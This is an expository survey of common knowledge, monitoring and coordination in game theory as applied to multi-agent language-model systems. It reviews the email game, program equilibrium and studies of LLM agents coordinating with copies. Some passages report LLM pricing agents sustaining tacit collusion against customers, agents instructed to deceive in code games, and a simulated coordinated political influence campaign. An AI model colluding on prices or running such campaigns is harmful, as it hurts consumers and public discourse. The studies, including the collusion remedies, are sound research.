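which is more than one half however small $\varepsilon$ is. If Lizzi's email disappeared, Joanna will play A. So B earns Lizzi at most $-4z+2(1-z)$, which is below −1, while A earns her 0. She plays A although she knows that the state is 2.

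The same reasoning applies to Joanna when her computer has sent one message, to Lizzi when hers has sent two, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes by induction that both play A however many messages have gone through. Each player's expected payoff is 1.02, the same as if there were no email. If the state were common knowledge, each would get 2.

*Faulty Communication*, a later paper on less artificial variants of the game, finds that the result still holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players, and that it may also hold when the players choose whether to send messages.

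### When nearly common knowledge is enough

Coordination fails in the email game because of how the players fall short of common knowledge, so the game doesn't show that coordination always requires it. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a weaker notion, common p-belief, which requires belief with probability at least $p$ instead of knowledge. Everyone must believe the fact with at least that probability, everyone must believe with at least that probability that everyone does, and so on.

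They also gave an equivalent definition that avoids the infinite list. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone assigns it a probability of at least $p$. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone assigns the fact a probability of at least $p$.

In state 2 of the email game, a player who thinks that the other will play B with probability $q$ expects $2q-4(1-q)$ from B and 0 from A. So B is worth playing if $q$ is at least 2/3, and common p-belief in state 2 with $p=2/3$ is enough for the players to coordinate on B. But wherever the chain of confirmations stops, the player still waiting for a reply thinks it slightly more likely than not that her own last message failed. This keeps the highest $p$ the players can reach just below one half, even after a thousand messages.

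Without the confirmations, Lizzi's computer sends one email and nothing comes back. Lizzi is 99% sure that the email arrived, and Joanna knows it arrived if she has it, so its delivery is a 0.99-evident event. There is now an equilibrium in which Lizzi plays B in state 2 and Joanna plays B when she gets the email, and each expects about 1.97 or more. Both players always choosing A is also an equilibrium, so coordination on B is possible but not guaranteed. With the automatic confirmations, the players had more information but could not coordinate on B.

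This assumes that the players carry the induction through and expect each other to do the same. Two language-model agents might play B after one or two confirmations, and do well because neither completed the induction.

### Ten prompts and one board

Suppose an operator wants ten agents to move their records to a new database at noon. As in the email game, each agent gets 2 if all ten move. An agent that moves while any other stays gets −4, and an agent that stays gets 0.

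If the operator pastes the instruction into ten agents' private prompts, every agent will know it, but none will know whether the others do. The operator could add, "All ten agents have received this same message, including this sentence." An agent that trusts the message then knows that the others know the instruction, that they know the others know it, and so on. But the agent can't check that the message is true. If a faulty script delivered it to only seven agents, their contexts would look the same as if all ten had received it.

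A single notice on a shared board works like the teacher's announcement if all the agents know that all of them read the board. This condition is demanding because each agent has to know that the others can open the board, that they will do so before noon, and that the notice will still be in their contexts when they act.

Given the payoffs, however, an agent needs to be only 2/3 sure that the other nine have read the notice. If each agent has an independent 99% chance of reading it in time, one that has read it can be $0.99^9\approx 91\%$ sure that the others have too. If the chance is 95%, this falls to 63%, so a cautious agent should stay put even though any particular colleague has very probably read the notice. The probability that everyone has read it falls as the group grows, so a larger group needs a more reliable board.

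### Programs that read each other

An agent can also predict another without any messages if it knows how the other makes decisions. In the extreme case, it can read the other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes games in which each player submits a program that takes the opponent's source code as input and then chooses an action. If no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs, the programs form a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

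In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and the players submit programs that can read each other's text. One such program cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium outcome, even in a single round.

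Letting programs read each other's code makes the opponent's action depend on which program the player submits, which seeing the opponent's move could not do. After the exchange, each player must also take the action its program outputs.

The exact-copy program is fragile. Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the comparison fails if the other program is written differently, even if it behaves identically. An extra space or a renamed variable would be enough, so cooperative programs written independently by two companies would defect against each other.

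One repair is a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two such programs meet, each one's action depends on what it can prove about the other. This looks circular, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves it. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then it can prove $P$. Let $P$ be the statement that both programs cooperate. If $P$ is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, so $P$ is true. The system can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$, and both programs cooperate even if they are worded differently. Against a program that always defects, the proof-seeker finds no proof (assuming that the system proves only truths), so it defects.

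Glass reports that researchers have achieved this only for agents written in a purpose-built fragment of provability logic, in a 2014 paper, and considers it hopeless in practice to verify arbitrary hostile programs. In an open tournament in 2013, programs received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly. A program can instead simulate its opponent and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Later theory avoids this by having each program cooperate without simulating in, say, 1% of cases, chosen at random, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops.

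### Language models as readers of code and strategies

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tested, was right 88% of the time when they hid the strategies' names and 84% when they also scrambled every other identifier.

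They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After every ten-round match, each agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceivers didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of how the three types would spread through a population, both the honest and the deceptive type could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. In a harder game about collecting coins, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both, so open code did not guarantee cooperation.

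It is also hard to tell how much the open code contributed. The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple reciprocal strategies like tit for tat, which could sustain cooperation without access to code because each match lasted ten rounds.

Glass replaced programs with short strategy documents in plain language. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with the other, the recipient, or takes all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 makes this choice by reading both players' documents and applying the dictator's. In a tournament of nine strategies, the seven that took account of the recipient's document all finished above the two that always shared or always took. The winning strategy was to share if and only if the recipient would share in return. When both players used that strategy,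 it was consistent for both to share or for both to take, and the model chose sharing.

The design favours conditional sharing in two ways. With a sum of 60 and Glass's logarithmic payoffs, receiving one share makes up for giving about five. More importantly, the model carries out each document as written, so a player can't publish a generous strategy and follow a selfish one. When an agent reads another company's description of that company's agent, it has no guarantee that the other agent will behave as described.

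### Facing a copy

Many multi-agent systems run several copies of one model, and an operator can tell them so in a sentence. If the copies reason alike, each can predict the others by asking what it would do itself. Some theorists argue that an agent should therefore cooperate with its copy in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because the two will choose alike and both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. Superrationality, as this idea is known, is controversial because an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, and defecting gives the agent a better outcome whatever the copy does.

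In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that the other players ran the same model and had them play single-round games without communication. Their scale runs from −1 for the worst possible joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 set at the payoff of the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna did well overall but scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public-goods game and a game where the players want to match but prefer different options. Most of the eleven smaller open-weight models also scored above 0 in games that reward matching.

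The results reversed when players had to choose different actions. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in these games, close to the worst possible outcome. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this to a problem identical agents face in congestion games, where they can know that they are copies and still not know who should do what. In games between teams, which only the open-weight models played, nearly all scores fell below 0 once each agent had three possible actions.

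However, they did not compare these scores with the same models' scores without the sentence about copies. A model that cooperates with everyone would score just as well in the prisoner's dilemma.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They share all payoffs. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal to Bob by switching a light on or off at no cost. She can also pay 5 to remove the wall between them, so that Bob sees the animal and they net 5, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5.

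If Alice and Bob both know that "on" means cat, they score 10. Without a convention, Bob learns nothing from the light and a guess scores 0 on average, so strangers should remove the wall, which guarantees them 5. The models often left the wall up. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat while GPT-5.2 read it as dog, and each described its own choice as the natural one. Pairs of different models scored well below 5.

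Playing with a copy should help a model that has a stable idea of the natural signal, since it could expect the copy to share that idea. Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with itself. But Hayler and colleagues found that three other models played worse when told, truthfully, that their partner was an identical instance. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal was useless to any partner. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-32B-Think, had removed the wall over 95% of the time, but once told about their partner, they removed it only about 50% of the time when they saw a dog.

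The difference between the two studies probably comes from what the copies read. In a matching game, both players read nearly the same text and have to give the same answer, so a model's own inclination is a good guide to its copy's. In Cat & Dog, Alice and Bob have different roles and contexts, so a signal chosen in one role may not mean the same thing to a reader in the other, even if their weights are identical. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so even copies with matching contexts can act differently, unlike the exact copies in Tennenholtz's argument.

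In a separate test of signalling between isolated instances, *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) found weaker coordination across models than within one. Two different models succeeded on 53% to 83% of 30 word pairs. Same-model pairs score 100% in this comparison by construction, so it shows that other models can interpret some of a model's signals but doesn't measure the size of the gap.

Hayler and colleagues found that adding a short rule to each prompt helped, even though it told the agents nothing about their partners. The rule says to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. With it, the models consistently removed the wall. Across nine games, the rule reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. This counts against the strong form of the claim about information structure, because a rule for each agent worked where accurate information about the partner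 had made things worse. But in games where the players could have built up a convention as they played, agents with the rule kept taking the safe option instead.

### Knowing who is on the team

Knowing which agents are on the same side is different from knowing how they reason. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye et al., 2026) simulated a political influence campaign on a social network of 50 agents. The campaign agents had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start, while the rest played ordinary users.

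Orlando and colleagues ran three versions, ten times each, with Llama 3.3 70B. In the first, campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, their prompts also named their teammates. In the third, they met privately every five steps to review results and propose tactics, and a separate agent merged the proposals into a common strategy.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint deliberation |
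| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Density of links among campaign agents | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Similarity of their posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Average number of posts in a cascade | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |

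Orlando and colleagues conclude that naming teammates produces nearly as much coordination as joint deliberation. This is true of who interacts with whom and mostly true of how far posts spread, but less true of content. The list of names accounts for only a fifth of the increase in the similarity of posts and less than half of the increase in re-sharing the same material. That makes sense, because an agent can learn from a list of names whom to support but not what to say. The hashtag figures are also uncertain, since the first one varied widely between runs.

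Even before the campaign agents were told their teammates' names, 83% of their re-shares went to one another, perhaps because they could recognize teammates by the hashtag and similar messages. Removing a list of members from the prompts may therefore not stop such agents from finding one another. The simulation had no moderators and a higher proportion of campaign agents than real networks do, and smaller models often failed to produce usable campaign posts. The figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing the three versions.

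This kind of coordination doesn't require common knowledge. An agent can re-share a teammate's post without knowing whether the teammate has the same list, and it loses little if the teammate never re-shares anything in return.

### Conventions without common knowledge

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis made common knowledge part of his definition of a convention. He held that people follow a convention partly because they all know that they all follow it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) showed that LLM agents can follow a convention with much less shared knowledge. In their experiment, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see the choices and results from its last five meetings. Its prompt mentioned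 a co-player but not that either belonged to a larger group.

With all four models, the whole population settled on one letter. Three of the models took at most about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 also agreed. The process requires no reasoning about what others know. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 70B agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after it succeeded and switched 97.3% of the time after it failed. As more agents used a letter, it succeeded more often and so spread further.

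So agents don't need common knowledge to arrive at a convention. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that agents with a shared store can coordinate without even knowing that others exist. But Ashery's agents could fail many times while they learned, and each failure lost them only half of what a success earned. The generals have one attempt and no feedback before it. Common knowledge, or a high enough common p-belief, matters most when agents must act together the first time and an agent that acts alone loses a lot.

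A group that finds its convention by trial and error also doesn't choose which one it gets. Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked Q and M about equally often, yet populations of them tended to settle on M. The bias appeared once the agents had some history, so tests of single agents without one would not have revealed it. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time.

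Such a convention may also be easy to overturn. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. The number ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Among Llama 3.1 agents, a consensus on Q switched to M even without any such agents.

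## Seeing what others do

The agents in Ashery's experiment could settle on a convention because each saw its partner's choice after every meeting. In game theory, monitoring is what the players of a repeated game learn about one another's past actions. Under perfect monitoring, every player sees every earlier action. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal, such as the total in a common pool, which depends on their actions but may not reveal them. Under private monitoring, each player sees a signal that the others don't.

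A shared log of every move gives a team of software agents perfect monitoring, and a dashboard showing only the team's total output gives them public monitoring. If each agent sees only the replies to its own messages, monitoring is private, and cooperation is hardest to sustain. If only A has evidence that B defected, and A defects in return, B may think the attack was unprovoked. A public signal avoids this problem because both agents know that both have seen it, so they can start and stop punishing together.

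### How patient the players must be

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets $R=3$ if both cooperate, $P=1$ if both defect and $T=5$ for defecting on a cooperator. Two players repeat the game with no known last round, and each values a payoff in the next round at $\delta$ times the same payoff now. $\delta$ can stand for patience or for the probability of another round.

Suppose both play grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets $R$ in every round. One who defects gets $T$ once and $P$ from then on. Cooperating is at least as good if

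$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}=\frac{5-3}{5-1}=0.5.$$

Now suppose a defection stays hidden for an extra round, so that the partner only starts to punish two rounds after it. The defector gets $T$ twice before the payoff drops to $P$. The condition becomes

$$\delta^2\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ \sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71.$$

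With a delay of $k$ rounds, the threshold is the $k$-th root of 0.5. The last column of the table gives the average length of the game at the threshold when $\delta$ is the chance of another round.

| Rounds until punishment starts | Smallest $\delta$ | Average number of rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 7.7 |
| 25 | 0.97 | 37 |

In a two-player game, the victim would normally notice a defection because its own payoff drops from 3 to 0. Detection is therefore delayed only if payoffs also arrive late or there are enough players for one defection to go unnoticed.

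Monitoring can also miss things altogether. If the partner notices each defection only with probability $q$, a player can go on defecting until it is unlucky, and the threshold is

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{(T-R)+q(R-P)}.$$

This gives 0.67 if the partner notices half of all defections and 0.91 if it notices a tenth.

Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, no matter how patient they are or how well they can see each other's actions.

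### Secret price cuts and noisy prices

The same reasoning applies whether or not the players' cooperation benefits anyone else. Two sellers face the same payoffs if "cooperate" means keeping prices high and "defect" means undercutting, and their customers pay more when they cooperate. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have no explicit agreement. Sellers need less patience to sustain it when they can see each other's prices sooner.

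George Stigler's 1964 theory of oligopoly centres on whether cartel members can detect each other's price cuts. A member gains most from a price cut that its rivals don't know about. The rivals have to infer the cut from the customers they lose, but they could also have lost those customers by chance. Stigler thought that public tenders, where the buyer opens sealed bids and announces every price, were ideal for catching price cutters. This procedure keeps public purchasing honest, but it also makes it easier for bidders to enforce collusion among themselves.

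In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter studied sellers who choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which also depends on random demand. When the price is low, a seller can't tell whether a rival has overproduced or demand was weak. In Green and Porter's equilibrium, the sellers respond to any price below a certain level with a price war of fixed length, then go back to limiting output. They fight these wars even though nobody has cheated, because overproducing would be profitable if low prices didn't trigger them.

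The prisoner's dilemma payoffs, read as averages, illustrate this. Let $\delta=0.9$, and suppose the price is low in 10% of rounds when both sellers show restraint and in 60% when one cheats. A three-round price war is slightly too short to deter cheating, but a four-round war is enough. With four-round wars, the sellers spend two sevenths of their time at war, and their discounted average payoff drops from 3 to about 2.5. If the price is low in 30% of rounds instead of 10% when both show restraint, even a permanent price war doesn't deter cheating.

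Keeping prices high also takes more patience when there are more sellers. If $n$ identical sellers share a market where the cheapest one takes all the customers, a seller who undercuts the others gets the whole profit once instead of $1/n$ of it in every round. Under perfect monitoring, the patience required is $1-1/n$, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

### Language models as sellers

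Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each agent's prompt contained the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits, plus notes the agent had written for itself. The agents didn't know how demand worked or that the rival was a program. The researchers told them to pursue long-run profit but didn't mention cooperating or retaliating. Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two prompts, and both prompts led to prices above the one-round Nash equilibrium.

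The agents behaved roughly as the theory of punishment suggests. When one lowered its price, the other tended to follow, and the response faded over several periods. Of 239 sentences about price wars in the agents' plans, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its original notes.

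But every agent in this experiment could see every price, so the experiment shows how much the instructions matter when monitoring is perfect, not what happens when agents can't see every price. One prompt told the agents not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the sellers earned close to a monopolist's profit. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and prices were markedly lower. The agents with the first prompt knew this too and said so when asked.

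Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same prompts and price history. The first prompt again produced higher prices, but only 76% of its runs ended above the Nash price and about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below Nash. Agents with the same information can therefore earn near-monopoly profits or set competitive prices, depending on the model and a few lines of instruction. Garra also tried three remedies, all of which left the rival's prices visible. A warning in the prompt reduced overpricing but did not end it. Charging agents the damages a court might be expected to award brought prices close to Nash, and adding a third seller that priced at random lowered them even more.

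*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the agents' patience by specifying a discount factor. Patient agents converged on high prices and impatient ones priced competitively, as the theory predicts. Two patient agents charged about 22% more than the Nash price. Three charged 36% more, though they took longer to converge, while four charged 11% more and five charged 3% more. The drop after three fits the theory, but the rise from two to three doesn't. Collusion also broke down when a language-model agent faced a Q-learning agent, which learns by trial and error what each price tends to earn. The paper attributes this to the Q-learner's inability to interpret the other agent's cooperative pricing. If that is right, an agent has to understand what its rival is trying to do, as well as see its prices, for collusion to hold.

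*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to varying what sellers see. The sellers offered identical goods, and the cheaper one took the whole market. Some language-model agents set a price every period after reading a raw history that included the rival's prices. When two of these agents competed, they could keep prices high. Other agents read a summary of their own profits every 25 periods and produced a probability distribution, from which software drew their prices for the next 25. When two of these competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

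There are at least two reasons to expect this difference. An agent of the second kind may leave a price cut unanswered for up to 25 periods, which raises the required patience to 0.97 in a two-seller market. Because it draws its prices at random, a rival also can't easily tell a deliberate cut from an accidental one. But the answer format, the interval between decisions and the history all changed together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the rival's prices.

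Bichler and colleagues also tested conventional learning algorithms and found that visibility made markets competitive faster. Pairs of algorithms that used the rival's price settled at competitive prices within 10,000 periods, while pairs that didn't needed a median of 600,000. The faster algorithms used the rival's price to calculate what they would have earned at every other price, not to threaten the rival. However, two copies of an algorithm called UCB, which learned only from their own profits, stayed near the maximum price. So sellers can end up with high prices without monitoring each other, and monitoring helps them collude only if they use it to reward and punish.

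### Ten agents and up to ninety links

Ilami and Heydari varied what agents could see of one another. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B played six games, each for 20 rounds. Each agent always saw its own history and an anonymous report on the group's last result, such as the total in the pool. After the first round, the experimenters added $K$ observation links at random. A link let one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. $K$ ranged from 0 to 90, with every agent seeing every other at 90. The agents could not send messages. The experimenters tested seven values of $K$, four network shapes and four schedules for switching links on and off. They ran each of these 15 settings in all six games with 12 random seeds, for 1,080 episodes in total.

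The table gives the group's total payoff, discounted by 5% per round. The rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how consistently the total rose with $K$.

| Game | Rules | No links | 90 links | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit | Take a safe 10, or pay 8 to try an unknown option worth 24 | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
| Sum-guessing | Pick 0–50; the sum should hit a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
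| Stag hunt | Stag pays 20 if all ten choose it, otherwise 0; hare pays 12 | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | Pay in 0–20 tokens; the pool is worth 5 times as much, shared equally | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Threshold public goods | Pay in 0–20 tokens; once the pool has reached 800, the group gets 400 every round | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| El Farol bar | The bar pays 10 if fewer than seven go, otherwise −2; home pays 1 | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

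Incentives match in the top three games, where what attracts a single agent broadly serves the group too, but not in the bottom three. Payoffs rose with more observation in the bandit and sum-guessing games, and fell with it in all three games without matching incentives. The stag hunt showed no significant trend because the agents mostly hunted the stag whatever they could see.

In the public-goods game, a group that contributed everything would have scored about 12,830, and one that contributed nothing about 2,566. The actual scores therefore correspond to an average contribution of roughly 13 tokens without links and just under 6 with all 90 links. In the bar game, ten agents who always stayed at home would have scored 128, slightly more than the fully informed group did.

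### Why the public-goods group did best without links

Links didn't help in the public-goods game, even though better monitoring is supposed to make cooperation easier. One reason is that the agents already had enough monitoring. If all ten contribute everything, each gets 100 per round. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens gets 110 that round, but only 20 per round afterward if the others stop contributing. Grim trigger can therefore sustain full contributions with a $\delta$ of only $10/90\approx0.11$, and the pool's total, which every agent saw, would reveal the missing tokens. Links added only the names of those who had held back, and agents had no way to punish one of them without hurting everybody.

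This explains why links were useless but not why they did harm. Ilami and Heydari attribute the harm to imitation. In their model, an agent's next action is

$$a_i^{t+1}=\eta\,\theta^*+(1-\eta-\kappa)\,a_i^t+\kappa\,\bar a_i^t,$$

where $\bar a_i^t$ is the average last action of the agents it observes, $\kappa$ is the strength of imitation, $\theta^*$ is a target towards which the group's results push everyone, and $\eta$ is the strength of that push. Suppose the target is 20 tokens, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\kappa$ is 0.4. An agent that contributed 10 tokens and saw others contribute 5 on average will contribute 2 + 5 + 2 = 9. Without anyone to imitate, it would have contributed 2 + 9 = 11.

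The more agents observe one another, the more their choices depend on one another, an effect called coupling. Whatever most agents are doing then spreads, so observation helps the group if most are acting in its interest but hurts it if most are free-riding.

The logs support the claim that agents imitate those they observe. In the public-goods game, an agent's next contribution was 0.38 tokens higher for each extra token in the average contribution of the agents it observed, holding its own last contribution constant. The contributions of agents it did not observe had almost no effect. Observed agents had a distinct influence in all six games. In the bar game, this influence was negative because an agent does better by avoiding the place the others went.

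But the equation can't produce the drop in contributions. When all the agents observe one another, the generous ones lower their contributions by exactly as much as the stingy ones raise theirs. The group's average in the next round is $\eta\theta^*$ plus $1-\eta$ times the current average, whatever $\kappa$ is. The total payoff in the public-goods game depends only on the average contribution, so the equation implies the same payoff with 90 links as with none. Ilami and Heydari present the equation as a caricature and leave open which behaviour will spread. Something else must have lowered the average. Perhaps the agents copied low contributions more readily than high ones, which would make sense if they were trying to avoid being exploited.

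The longer prompts may also have contributed, since none of the experimental conditions gave agents an equally long but irrelevant text.

### The threshold game and the two-cluster network

In the threshold game, the group's payoff dropped from 3,628 without links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to 3,572 with 70, and fell to 2,793 with 90. A group that never contributed would have earned about 2,566. Ilami and Heydari attribute the dip and recovery to two opposing effects of observation, which spreads free-riding but also helps agents coordinate on getting the pool to 800. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because results varied far more between seeds in the middle of the range than elsewhere, and the recovery may be largely due to a few lucky runs.

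They also fixed the number of links at 40 and changed who observed whom, using four networks: a "barbell" of two tightly connected clusters joined by a narrow bridge, a network with hubs, one where everybody had the same number of links, and one that mixed the whole group well. In the games with an incentive match, the shape made little or no difference. In the other three games, the network with hubs always gave the highest payoff and the barbell gave the lowest, between 13% and 33% less.

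In the public-goods game, the barbell group earned 6,189, about the same as a group with 70 random links. Theories of evolution among humans hold that clusters tend to protect cooperation, because cooperators inside a cluster do well and defectors can't easily displace them. Ilami and Heydari suggest that their agents copy what they see rather than what succeeds, so free-riding takes hold in each cluster and too little information crosses the bridge between clusters to correct it. They can't confirm this, because the four networks differ in several ways.

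The barbell's last place is also less certain than the ranking suggests. It was far behind in the public-goods game, but in the threshold game it scored 3,110 against the equal-links network's 3,135, a difference much smaller than the standard errors of about 130. The gap in the bar game was also modest, at 110 against 124.

The general rule that observation helps when incentives match and hurts when they don't has even weaker support. Six games can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. If the classification meant nothing, a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in 20, which gives the reported p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible with six games. The games were not a random sample either, since Ilami and Heydari had adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information could make a difference. The bar game was the only congestion game, and its prompt told agents that going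 to the bar was usually the better choice.

The results support a narrower conclusion that, in the model tested, observing others lowered payoffs in the public-goods game by about 40%. This effect is large and consistent even with 12 seeds per condition. The evidence that agents respond to the particular agents they observe is also strong, since it comes from about 26,000 decisions per game. These findings may not hold for other models, because all 1,080 episodes used one model with 7 billion parameters. A more capable model might use the same links to encourage contributions.

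### A manager that adjusts what agents see

An operator can vary what agents see during a game. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a manager that decided at each step what each agent would see. Twenty Llama 3 70B agents in a random network played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for 20 steps, with the same payoffs as above. After the first step, an agent always saw the last moves in its game with each neighbour. The manager could also show it the long-run cooperation records of itself and that neighbour, or of itself and its whole neighbourhood. The manager's reward was the total payoff of all agents.

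| What the agents saw | Cooperation, average | Cooperation, final step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whatever the manager picked | 88% | 100% |
| Last moves and the neighbourhood's record | 76% | 88% |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% |
| Last moves and the partner's record | 11% | 4% |

Separate tests of single decisions suggest why showing agents only the last moves worked fairly well. An agent always cooperated after mutual cooperation and always defected after a round in which only one player had cooperated. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49% of the time. Two such agents stuck in mutual defection will eventually both cooperate by chance, after about six rounds on average, and then keep cooperating.

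The partner's record seems to have prevented these fresh starts. The agents' first moves were close to random, so many agents had early defections on record. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer record makes agents less forgiving. A record of the whole neighbourhood harms cooperation less, perhaps because it doesn't single out the partner.

Each row of the table is based on only ten runs. The three comparisons also kept the type of information fixed, so it is unclear how much of the manager's advantage came from learning and how much from switching itself. The agents were also sensitive to wording. They consistently defected on their opening move, but when instructed to act as if taking part in the scenario, they opened with cooperation about half the time. When the prompts gave cooperation rates as numbers, the agents reacted so sharply to thresholds such as 70% that Chen and colleagues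 replaced the numbers with "rarely", "sometimes" and "often".

### Opaque networks

Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Illusion*, approach visibility from a different side, using theory and simulation without any language models. Their players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player picks at random, and a player at level $k$ responds to what it believes about the players below its level. What it believes depends on whom it sees. If $f(h)$ is the true share of players at level $h$, a level-$k$ player takes the share to be proportional to

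$$p^{\,k-h}f(h)\qquad\text{for } h<k,$$

where $p$, between 0 and 1, is the transparency of the network. At $p=1$ it sees the lower levels in their true proportions. At lower values, it mostly sees players who reason nearly as far as it does.

Suppose there are equally many players at levels 0, 1 and 2. In the transparent network ($p=1$), a level-3 player believes that each level makes up a third of the others. In the opaque network ($p=0.5$), it believes the shares are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, so it overestimates how sophisticated the others are. If everyone has to guess two thirds of the average guess, and level-0 players guess 50 on average, the level-3 player guesses 24.7 in the transparent network and 21.0 in the opaque one.

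Ebrahimi and colleagues draw opposite recommendations from this for two kinds of game. In games where more sophisticated players put in more effort, and where each player tries harder if it expects others to, opacity raises total effort because players overestimate how sophisticated their rivals are. In games where players need to match one another, transparency is better because it brings their actions closer together. They also recommend opacity in markets where sellers might collude. This agrees with Stigler but adds no separate evidence, because they assume that seeing rivals pushes prices up and derive the best policy from that assumption.

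All three studies argue against full visibility as a default. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ilami and Heydari co-authored all three. The studies also differ in what they vary. Chen's manager and the observation links change what agents know about past actions, whereas opacity in Ebrahimi's model changes what agents believe about others' reasoning, in a game with no past actions.

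The coordination results are compatible, since transparency helps in Ebrahimi's matching games and links improved sum-guessing. Ebrahimi's effort theorem doesn't explain the higher contributions without links, because it doesn't cover the public-goods game. The theorem requires that one player's effort make another's more worthwhile, but a token put into the pool returns half a token to its owner whatever the others do.

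In both experiments, agents did well with totals or averages and worse when they also had records of particular individuals. This is a better candidate for a common finding than Ilami and Heydari's advice to disclose little when private and collective interests diverge. Taken literally, that advice conflicts with the prisoner's dilemma experiment, where those interests diverge but the kind of information mattered more than the amount. Adding the neighbourhood's record raised cooperation by 14 percentage points, while adding the partner's record lowered it by 51.

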